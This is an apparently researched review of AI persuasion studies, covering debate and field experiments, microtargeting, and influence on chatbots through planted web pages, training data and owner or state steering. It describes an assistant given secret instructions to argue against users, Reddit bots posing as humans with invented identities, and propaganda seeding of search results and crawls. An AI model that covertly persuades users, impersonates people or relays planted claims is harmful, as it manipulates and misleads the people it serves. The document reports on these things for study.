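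In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested two newer models on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 moved people 0.56 standard deviations away from their original position, and one with Claude Sonnet 5 moved them 0.82. These effects are very large for political persuasion, but they come from a single issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, so they do not show how much persuasion in general has grown since 2025.

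### Learning from evidence, or giving in to it

These results can be read as comforting or worrying. In the comforting reading, people heard arguments that were new to them and adjusted their views, as citizens are supposed to. The chatbots were polite, and they persuaded people more by offering evidence than by appealing to identity and emotion. Walter found that a chatbot reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine and immigration, and that persuasion worked particularly well when people learned something new. A referee for Lin and colleagues suggested that readers might find the results mildly reassuring, given the quality of cable news, social media and the political theories of friends and relatives.

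On the worrying interpretation, participants may be responding to the appearance of evidence, since nobody can check 22 claims during a short chat. A model can produce that appearance on either side of almost any question. The comforting interpretation, that people weigh each claim on its merits, fits poorly with the results from the condition in which a model made things up. If people were weighing claims this way, one would expect the extra falsehoods to make the model less persuasive. They did not clearly do so, though they did not make it more persuasive either.

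True claims can also mislead. A chatbot arguing for a lower speed limit might list every study in which deaths fell and leave out those in which they did not. A careful listener would allow for this selection, and there are signs that people do so to some extent. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had GPT-4.1 argue for the consensus view of academic economists and found that it persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. But the chatbot was instructed to be truthful and to argue for what most experts believe, so some people who discounted its arguments may have ended up less well informed.

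Deciding between the two readings requires some standard for healthy opinion change. *DeliberationBench* (2026) takes one from Deliberative Polls, in which a group of citizens studies and discusses an issue before answering a survey again. The researchers had people discuss proposals from earlier polls with one of six models, while a control group chatted about travel, and then compared the changes in opinion with those in the polls. A match would be some evidence that chatbots help people towards views they would reach by careful discussion. It would be weaker evidence about a chatbot instructed to win the argument, because the participants were supposed to treat the model as a discussion partner.

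The two readings are largely compatible. Changing one's mind in response to evidence is a good habit, but it depends on a reasonably honest and complete source. The habit therefore makes people vulnerable to a model selected for persuasion. In the terms of El-Sayed and colleagues, such a conversation can change from rational persuasion to manipulation as the model's claims get worse, and the user would probably not notice.

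### Paid participants and short conversations

Critics have several reasons to doubt that these effects would appear outside an experiment. One is that the participants were volunteers from paid online panels, and people who agree to argue with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that weighting their sample to match the British population by age, sex and education barely changed the results. They also cite research in which paid online participants and representative samples responded similarly to persuasion. They expect comparisons between methods to hold up better than the absolute effect sizes.

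When Velez and colleagues repeated the persuasive conversation about basic income with registered voters they had recruited by email, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 and 0.82 in the online panel. The two tests also differed in other ways, so recruitment may not explain the whole gap, but the smaller effect is a reason to treat the largest figures as upper estimates.

Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Some may have reported a change of mind because they thought the researchers wanted one. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the effect persisted, and people would have less reason to keep up the pretence a month later. Knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may also put people on their guard, so the experiments could either overstate or understate its influence.

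A more serious problem is that participants in the experiments hear from one advocate, while voters in a real campaign hear from several. If both parties had equally good chatbots and each voter talked to both, the effects might largely cancel out. The American results are consistent with this, because the pro-Harris and pro-Trump models each moved participants toward their candidate. Whoever had the better model or reached more people would still have an advantage, as would campaigns on obscure issues where nobody argues the other side.

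### When nobody has to pay attention

The hardest objection to answer is that experiments supply the attention that campaigns struggle to get. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, demanding political discussion with a chatbot. The best evidence on this comes from the main experiment by Velez and colleagues, who built their own general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it in the summer and autumn of 2026.

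For the first four weeks the assistant behaved normally so people could get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned one group to spend eight weeks with a version that had secret instructions to argue against the person's view on basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally, at most once per relevant session. The others kept the normal assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in a standard experiment.

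The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If support on one survey question counted as a vote, the campaign would have shifted about 1 person in 100, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the conversation would have shifted about 21 in 100.

Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the secret-persuasion group never encountered it at all. This was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But scarcity explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive exchange by 51 percentage points. The effect on those people can therefore be estimated as

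*0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations*

assuming that the instructions worked only through those exchanges. This is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The exchanges were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 words in the open chat. Any effect seems to have faded quickly, because people who had a chat where the subject could come up within a day of the final survey shifted more, by about 0.1 standard deviations. That comparison is only suggestive, because Velez and colleagues made it after seeing the data and people chose when to talk about the economy.

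A side experiment shows that subtlety was at most part of the problem. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly spoke favourably of it to some of them. Those participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slanted chatbot can change people's views when they set out to discuss the subject with it, even if it does not disclose its purpose.

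The main experiment may underestimate what a determined company could do, since the researchers kept the instructions mild and did not train the models to persuade. It may also overestimate the effect on ordinary users, because participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. Even with mild instructions, people in the secret-persuasion group were slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

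These results are consistent with the earlier experiments, because the open conversation had a large effect on the same population, using the same survey questions. The field experiment also shows that a large effect per conversation can coexist with a very small effect per user.

### Why simulated people are a poor substitute

Human trials are slow and expensive, so developers who want to test a new model in days can instead have it try to persuade another model. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues had ten recent models try to reverse the attitudes of a model playing a voter. The models succeeded in 82% to 99% of cases. In a second test, which involved manipulating a vote, they succeeded in 65% to 94%.

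These higher numbers are not directly comparable with the few points by which real voters moved. In the first test, any movement in the intended direction counted as success, however small. More importantly, the listener was a model whose training had rewarded it for being agreeable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards compliance and obedience.

They then retrained two listener models, using 9,566 records of human behaviour and rewards for holding on to strong opinions. Against the same persuaders, the average shift fell by about 60% in the smaller listener and 49% in the larger one, so a good part of the original score must have reflected how easily the listeners were swayed. The retrained listeners may be more realistic, but only a comparison with real people could show by how much.

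There is also reason to doubt that simulated listeners rank the persuaders correctly, though they might still be useful if they did. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate of the ten models in the first test and the highest in the second. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was level with the best in the first and well down the list in the second. Either the two tasks require quite different skills or the rankings depend heavily on the set-up.

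Another shortcut, with a related weakness, is to ask people to judge arguments. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) generated replies to old posts from a Reddit debating forum and showed them to paid workers alongside human replies that had changed the original poster's mind. In 83% of cases, the workers thought the machine's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. The posters never saw the machine's replies, so the study measured only the workers' guesses about persuasion.

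A simulated voter reads every word and never leaves the conversation. In the field experiment with the secretly persuasive assistant, much of the outcome depended on whether a conversation about the subject took place at all. In a test between two models, it always does. Such tests make more sense when the real target is a model, such as an agent that compares products or reads submissions on someone's behalf, because the developer needs to find out whether that model is too easily persuaded.

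## Tailoring messages to the individual

Many people who worry about AI persuasion expect its main strength to be knowledge of the listener. They fear that a campaign will use software to infer each person's traits from data such as Facebook likes, then have a model write the message most likely to move someone with those traits. The campaign could do this for millions of people, none of whom would see the others' messages. Software could already estimate personality from likes, posts and spending, as Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) explain in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, but people still had to write each version before language models removed most of that work.

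Political microtargeting, or sending different messages to narrow groups of voters, is older than language models. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica became notorious for using Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election. Researchers have struggled to establish how well microtargeting works. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) point out in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that microtargeting depends on different people responding differently to the same message. However, a good deal of earlier research suggests that a persuasive political message moves most groups by similar amounts.

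Suppose a council wants support for a new tram, and half the residents are commuters and half are shopkeepers. A message about journey times raises support by 6 points among commuters and 4 among shopkeepers, while a message about trade raises it by 3 and 5. Sending everyone the first message raises support by an average of 5 points, and sending each group its better message raises it by 5.5. If the council misclassifies a quarter of each group, the average gain from tailoring falls to 5 points, the same as sending everyone the first message.

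The most extensive study from before language models, by Ben Tappin and colleagues, found an advantage for microtargeting, but only on some issues. Velez and colleagues note that even randomly chosen messages in that study changed opinions on universal basic income, while attitudes to an immigration policy shifted clearly only with microtargeting.

### What counts as tailoring

Researchers use "personalisation" for at least three practices. Demographic targeting gives the model facts such as a person's age, education and political party. Personality matching tailors the message to a trait, such as extraversion. Adaptation changes the message during a conversation, as when a chatbot stops talking about ticket prices because the listener says that money isn't the problem.

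Almost any chatbot adapts to the user to some extent, which complicates the experiments. Even if researchers withhold a participant's profile from the model, the participant may reveal much of it in conversation. Comparing chatbots with and without a profile therefore measures what the profile adds, but is a poor measure of the effect of adaptation itself.

### Advertisements matched to personality

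Matz and colleagues ran seven studies with a total of 1,788 people, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, both now outdated. For example, they had GPT-3 write one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", then checked whether extraverts preferred the first. They tested 33 such effects, using messages about phones, trainers, holidays, exercise and climate policy. Thirty went in the expected direction, and 20 were statistically significant. Matching messages to personality worked fairly consistently for extraversion and openness to experience, but not for agreeableness.

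Most of these studies compared messages written for different personalities, so an extravert's preference for the matching advertisement could mean that it was good or that the other one was off-putting. Only the last study, with 297 people, used a generic advertisement for comparison. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw an advertisement tailored to their most pronounced trait said they would pay $117 more than people who saw the generic one, on a scale that went up to $2,000. The difference for Nike trainers was not statistically significant.

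The political effects were modest. When participants read several speeches on climate action, those who were one standard deviation more liberal offered about $2 more, out of a possible $100, to politicians whose speeches appealed to liberal rather than conservative values. In a later study where each participant read only one speech, matching still improved ratings of the speech but had no significant effect on how much people would donate.

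Disclosure does not seem to remove the advantage of tailoring. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities, and this made no detectable difference. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that pop-up warnings on political advertisements did not eliminate the advantage either (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

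### Debates with and without personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested demographic targeting in live debates. Each of the 900 American participants spent about ten minutes arguing an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

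GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who had no such data. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with the data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, since odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812 / 2.812. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, an increase that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

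It is easy to mistake the 81.2% for the benefit of personal data, but it also includes the benefit of replacing a person with GPT-4. The estimate for the data alone is

*1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487*

or a 48.7% increase in the odds. The original paper called this difference statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07 instead of 0.04, and the uncertainty interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The estimate still favours personal data, but the experiment does not establish that the data helped.

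The mistaken reading persists. A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cited 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and used the figure to justify personalising the messages in its own experiment.

In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data had a 0.36-point advantage over human opponents on a five-point scale. Participants in the other conditions tended to move further towards the side they had been told to argue, so part of GPT-4's advantage came from avoiding this shift, not from winning people over.

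### Political messages where tailoring added little

Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write 200-word political messages for 8,587 Americans in 2023. Some people read a generic message, some read one tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, and others read one tailored to attributes they did not have. The results below show the percentage points of added support compared with people who read nothing.

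| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

Overall, the tailored messages did no better than the generic ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Giving GPT-4 more attributes made no clear difference.

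Argyle and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4 messages on immigration and on politics in schools, in two studies of more than 1,800 people each. Tailored and generic messages both moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The studies were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points between the two kinds of message, but could have missed a smaller one.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising a conversation in their British experiments, which had enough participants to detect a small gain. They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it, fine-tuned models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine other personal details, and trained a reward model to use all of this when choosing replies. The average gain was 0.43 percentage points (uncertainty interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average persuasive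 effect of 9.4 points in those experiments. No method gained more than one point in any study.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compare tailored messages with. On NATO, tailored messages were 4.7 points more persuasive than wrongly tailored ones but 2.8 points less persuasive than generic ones. Testing only the first pair would have made microtargeting look effective. Most of Matz and colleagues' comparisons were between tailored and wrongly tailored messages, while Salvi and colleagues' best-known figure compares a machine with a person. The studies that compared tailored political messages directly with generic ones from the same model found little or no gain from tailoring.

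The studies also used different data. Matz and colleagues named a measured personality trait in the prompt, which gave the model a clear instruction about style. Age and party are a much weaker guide to which argument someone will find convincing. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or written for a stereotype that put off real members of the group. But poor data can't be the whole explanation, because in the British experiments even people's own stated reasons added very little.

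The outcomes are harder to reconcile because Matz and colleagues asked people how persuasive an advertisement was and what they would pay, while the political studies measured changes of opinion. One of these measures can change without the others. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot asking for charitable donations varied its emotional language or apparent personality. People's trust and empathy changed, but their donations did not change consistently.

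A message's effect on opinions may not predict its effect on actions. In experiments with 14,779 people, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots raised the share who signed real petitions by as much as 19.7 percentage points, but there was no evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Tailoring that barely changes opinions could therefore still affect donations or turnout, though this would need to be tested separately.

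Simulated audiences have been misleading here too. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which tests on simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would make people's behaviour much greener. Real participants who used a personalised chatbot showed no significant change compared with those who used an unpersonalised one.

The two sides disagree less than their main results suggest. Teeny and Matz objected that one negative result could not show that AI is unable to improve personalised persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, and they expect that an advantage may appear with better models or other methods.

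### Large ratios and small numbers

The number of people persuaded by an 81.2% increase in the odds depends on how many would have agreed anyway. If 50 people in 100 would have agreed, the increase raises that number to about 64. It would raise 10 to about 17, and 2 to less than 4.

Small absolute gains can still matter when the audience is large. If a generic advertisement wins over 2 readers in 1,000 and a tailored one wins over 3, the tailored version is 50% more effective but gains only one extra person per 1,000 readers. Among a million readers, tailoring would raise the number of votes won from 2,000 to 3,000, and the extra 1,000 would be enough to decide a close race.

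Tailoring messages with a model costs so little that even a very small gain could justify it, so its popularity is weak evidence that it works. The developers of the Malaysian platform evidently valued voter records, but we cannot tell from this whether the records made their messages more persuasive.

Averages can also hide effects on small groups. If a message keeps 2 in 100 people from voting in a group that makes up a twentieth of the electorate, overall turnout falls by only 0.1 percentage points. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticises research on digital platforms for focusing on averages and often neglecting differences between groups. This concerns the choice of whom to reach, which a campaign can make without changing its message.

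### The Reddit experiment

The best-known attempt to test tailoring outside a survey was on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written replies there. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than a thousand such replies. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. According to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*, a separate bot scanned users' profiles to help personalise the replies.

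The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the researchers' defence that they had checked every comment for harm, that disclosure would have made the study unworkable, and that its importance justified breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

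The main objection was that people who had come to talk to other people became experimental subjects without their consent. Asking every user for consent might well have spoiled the experiment, but the researchers could have approached the moderators, who said they had helped with other studies. Critics also thought the experiment had damaged the forum, since its members now had reason to wonder whether they were arguing with bots.

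A university ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, describing the risks as minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer then threatened legal action. The university told Engadget that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025).

A draft had already circulated, and PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* repeated in its headline the draft's claim that AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. Without the human success rate, readers can't tell from this ratio how often the AI posts changed minds. If human replies changed 3 minds in 100, the bots changed 9 to 18 in 100, but if humans changed 3 in 1,000, the bots changed 9 to 18 in 1,000.

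Even a reliable ratio would not isolate the effect of tailoring. Unlike honest commenters, the bots could claim whatever experience suited the argument, so invented credentials may account for some of their success. The people they answered had also asked for counterarguments, which most voters have not. However persuasive the bots were, the experiment does show that AI accounts with false life stories could take part in a moderated forum for months without the moderators' knowledge.

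### Assistants that remember their users

Most of these studies lasted minutes, while several popular assistants can now draw on months of earlier conversations. Those conversations could reveal what someone fears or whose opinion they respect, which could help a model tailor its messages better than a list of demographics would. They could also let the model learn by trial and error what persuades that person. *MERIT* (2026) describes a research system designed for persuasion over several years. The system keeps separate records of past sessions, the person's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies worked, and what concessions the person made. Learning this way would be harder for an ordinary assistant, because a chat shows whether a user agrees at the time but not whether they still agree the next day.

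The field experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to testing political persuasion by a familiar assistant. Participants who already used AI could import a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant. Average trust in the new assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, during the four weeks before the secret persuasion began. Weekly surveys over the next eight weeks showed no clear sign that the persuasive effect was growing. However, every group had the same personalisation, so the experiment can't show what it contributed.

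*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of personalisation, though for relationship advice rather than politics. For five days, 992 people talked for 15 to 20 minutes a day with a model that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a summary of a long questionnaire, or one that had neither. With all three versions, people felt closer to the model and rated it more competent as the days passed. Personalisation made no significant difference to either measure, or to how many impossible suggestions people accepted from the model in a test of over-reliance.

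People whose model retained information about them accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than people whose model did not, and the amount of personal information they disclosed grew faster over the five days. These effects were small and came from exploratory analyses. The researchers did not correct for the number of outcomes they examined, so some of the effects may be due to chance. If the increase in disclosure is real, it could reinforce itself, because each disclosure gives the model more information for tailoring its messages.

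Five days is also little time to learn about a person. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italians who each discussed one subject, such as climate change, with the same model once a week for four weeks. After every session, participants reported how far their opinion had changed. The data could show whether people become easier or harder to persuade with repetition, but the study had no comparison group that skipped the conversations. The final data include only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered, mostly because the others did not complete every session, so those who remained may have been unusually willing to keep talking with a chatbot.

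## Influence through the assistants people already consult

A chatbot can mislead voters who ask it about a war or an election, without anyone having to send them a message. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* cites the Reuters Institute's 2026 report on digital news, in which 10% of people worldwide, and 17% of those aged 18 to 24, used chatbots for news. An answer can be misleading because an outsider has planted text for the chatbot to find, because the chatbot's owner or a government steers what it tells users, or because the model makes a mistake. The user may see the same wrong answer in all three cases.

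### Search results and training data

Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes creating a web page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The writer based the ranking on a championship that does not exist and put their own name first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking.

Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through web search, because developers do not retrain their models overnight. When a chatbot searches the web, software adds the pages it finds to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. A planted page can therefore affect answers within hours, but only while the search returns it, and the company can block the site.

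Text gets into training data more slowly. A crawler, a program that copies web pages, has to save the page to an archive, and the page then has to pass the developer's filters. If it does, pre-training adjusts the model's weights to it, and the model may later repeat its claims without searching. Users then have no link to check, and there is no site to block. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes a full and very expensive retraining as the only fix.

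Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, tested how search results affect a model's answers about territorial disputes. When a model's search returned articles from a country's state media, its answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was largest with English-language articles, which these governments aim mainly at foreigners.

### The Pravda network

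The best-known suspected attempt to plant claims on a large scale is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) counts 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages since June 2023, with about 18,000 more appearing each day. The sites only copy material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

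Few people seem to read the Pravda network's sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots more than at people (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). A month earlier, the pro-Kremlin propagandist John Mark Dougan had told a Moscow roundtable that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI" (Sadeghi, *AI and Data Voids*, 2025). So the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, though his remark does not prove that anyone built this network for that purpose.

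DFRLab looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train AI models. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That number is tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release, but the articles could matter on subjects that few other sites cover.

A model does not necessarily learn what the Common Crawl web archive contains. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training, the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The archive held at least 17 copies of that article. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by a different Russian operation, although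 the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared, so the test could not show whether any model has learned from them. The evidence for DFRLab's conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data is therefore stronger for RT than for Pravda.

Some attempts to influence models through their training data fail for mundane reasons. Common Crawl archives many pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, without their text, because the pages load it with JavaScript, which the crawler does not run. Developers can also remove suspect sites before training, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing this with the Pravda network.

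### Planted claims and missing sources

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. Sadeghi, an editor there, reports that the chatbots repeated the stories as fact a third of the time. NewsGuard also sells AI companies a product for blocking false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

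Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, and that it did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), only four of which used the links to support a falsehood. About a third of the rest presented the Pravda sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports".

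The links appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, subjects with so few reliable sources that a search returns whatever exists. They argue that if the network had corrupted the chatbots, its links should also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

This is a better argument against corrupted training data than against planted search results. Someone who invents a story also creates the void around it, because no reputable outlet has reported an event that did not happen. Sadeghi gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor whom Russia supposedly killed in Ukraine. Several chatbots repeated the story, although Denmark's military denied that any such instructor existed. Planting can therefore work because other sources are lacking. Alyukov and colleagues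 acknowledge that people can create voids deliberately, but their results still suggest that ordinary users rarely encounter these claims.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested a deliberately unfavourable case by building its questions from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers, including answers that also warned against it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it and Claude in 28%, or roughly 34% and 20% of all answers.

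GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral sometimes found no evidence for the claim, sometimes attributed it to Russia's defence ministry, and sometimes confirmed it. People asking the same question could therefore get either a correct answer or propaganda.

Blocking known propaganda sites may not help much. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the sites appeared in the results for 1 of 34 matched answers, down from 30. But 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too close to show a difference. NewsGuard similarly found in May 2025 that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but repeated the same stories from other unreliable sites.

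The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that Prigozhin founded. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the group was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT, and Mistral said that the raw model in the study was different from its finished product.

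In *AI Manipulation*, Miller, who co-wrote the Demos study, blames generative engine optimisation, a growing trade in making web pages more likely to appear in chatbots' answers. *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, accepts that chatbots went along with leading questions about one time in six, but does not accept that Russia had rigged its sites to achieve this. The objection is fair, because showing that the rigging caused the answers would require comparing the optimised pages with plain versions of the same text.

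If someone planted the text, the resulting wrong answer counts as misuse, like the false election date that the invented foreign agency planted.

### Steering by owners and governments

A chatbot's owner can shape its answers without planting anything, because it writes the instructions that precede every user's question. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's response software. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples of developers' direct control over answers: xAI's admission, and Google's suspension of Gemini's pictures of people after some proved historically inaccurate.

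Users noticed the change to Grok because the replies were so out of place. An instruction to describe one party's tax plan slightly more favorably would be much harder to spot.

Chinese developers also have to satisfy their government. Waight and colleagues note that the output of DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, closely matched the Chinese government's political preferences. In NewsGuard's tests, DeepSeek was the only leading chatbot that gave China's official position on the massacre in Bucha instead of identifying it as a Russian atrocity. Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, compared nine current models and found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. Even its English answers used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

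*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift in Chinese models that interpret images, from refusing requests about sensitive subjects to answering them with a different framing. Users can at least see from a refusal that a subject is sensitive, but they may not realize that anything is missing from a reframed answer.

A government can also influence chatbots it does not control, perhaps without trying to. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages matching articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found matches in 1.64% of documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

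To test whether such text changes a model, researchers gave extra pre-training to Llama 2 13B, a small open model. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and ordinary web text had a similar but weaker effect.

Commercial models show a pattern that fits this explanation. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English. They saw the answers translated into one language and without labels. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time on questions unrelated to China.

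Waight and colleagues then studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press was, the more models tended to favour its government in the local language compared with English. Messing repeated the analysis with current models and 38 countries and found a very strong correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. However, people in unfree countries may also write more favourably about their governments out of fear or conviction, and companies do not disclose exactly what they train their models on. The experiment with Llama makes state media a more convincing explanation than the correlation would on its own.

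The language of a question also affects which sources a chatbot cites. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state-controlled outlets in answers to Mandarin prompts as to English ones. For Russian prompts and Russian state media, the ratio was 5.3. Some difference is unsurprising, since these outlets publish heavily in those languages.

Independent publishers may be adding to the imbalance by blocking web crawlers to protect their work. Li and colleagues studied pages from state-owned, state-funded and public media in English web crawls. Outlets under state editorial control supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The most recent increase came mainly from independent outlets blocking crawlers rather than from more propaganda. Together, all these media supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of pages in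 Uyghur.

The actors in these cases have the power to influence assistants without breaking any AI company's terms of service. xAI can rewrite Grok's instructions, and the Chinese government can tell newspapers what to print. If Mistral had told its model to trust Russia's defence ministry, the user asking about Volnoye would have seen the same confident "yes" that a planted article could produce. But the engineers who could correct the answer would work for the company that gave the instruction, so outsiders would have to rely on published instructions and comparisons with rival models to detect the problem.

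### Errors nobody planned

Chatbots also give wrong answers when neither propagandists nor owners have interfered. A model may misread a source, accept the false premise of a question, or agree with the user because its training rewarded user approval. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in which about one in nine factual claims had no support in the cited sources. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

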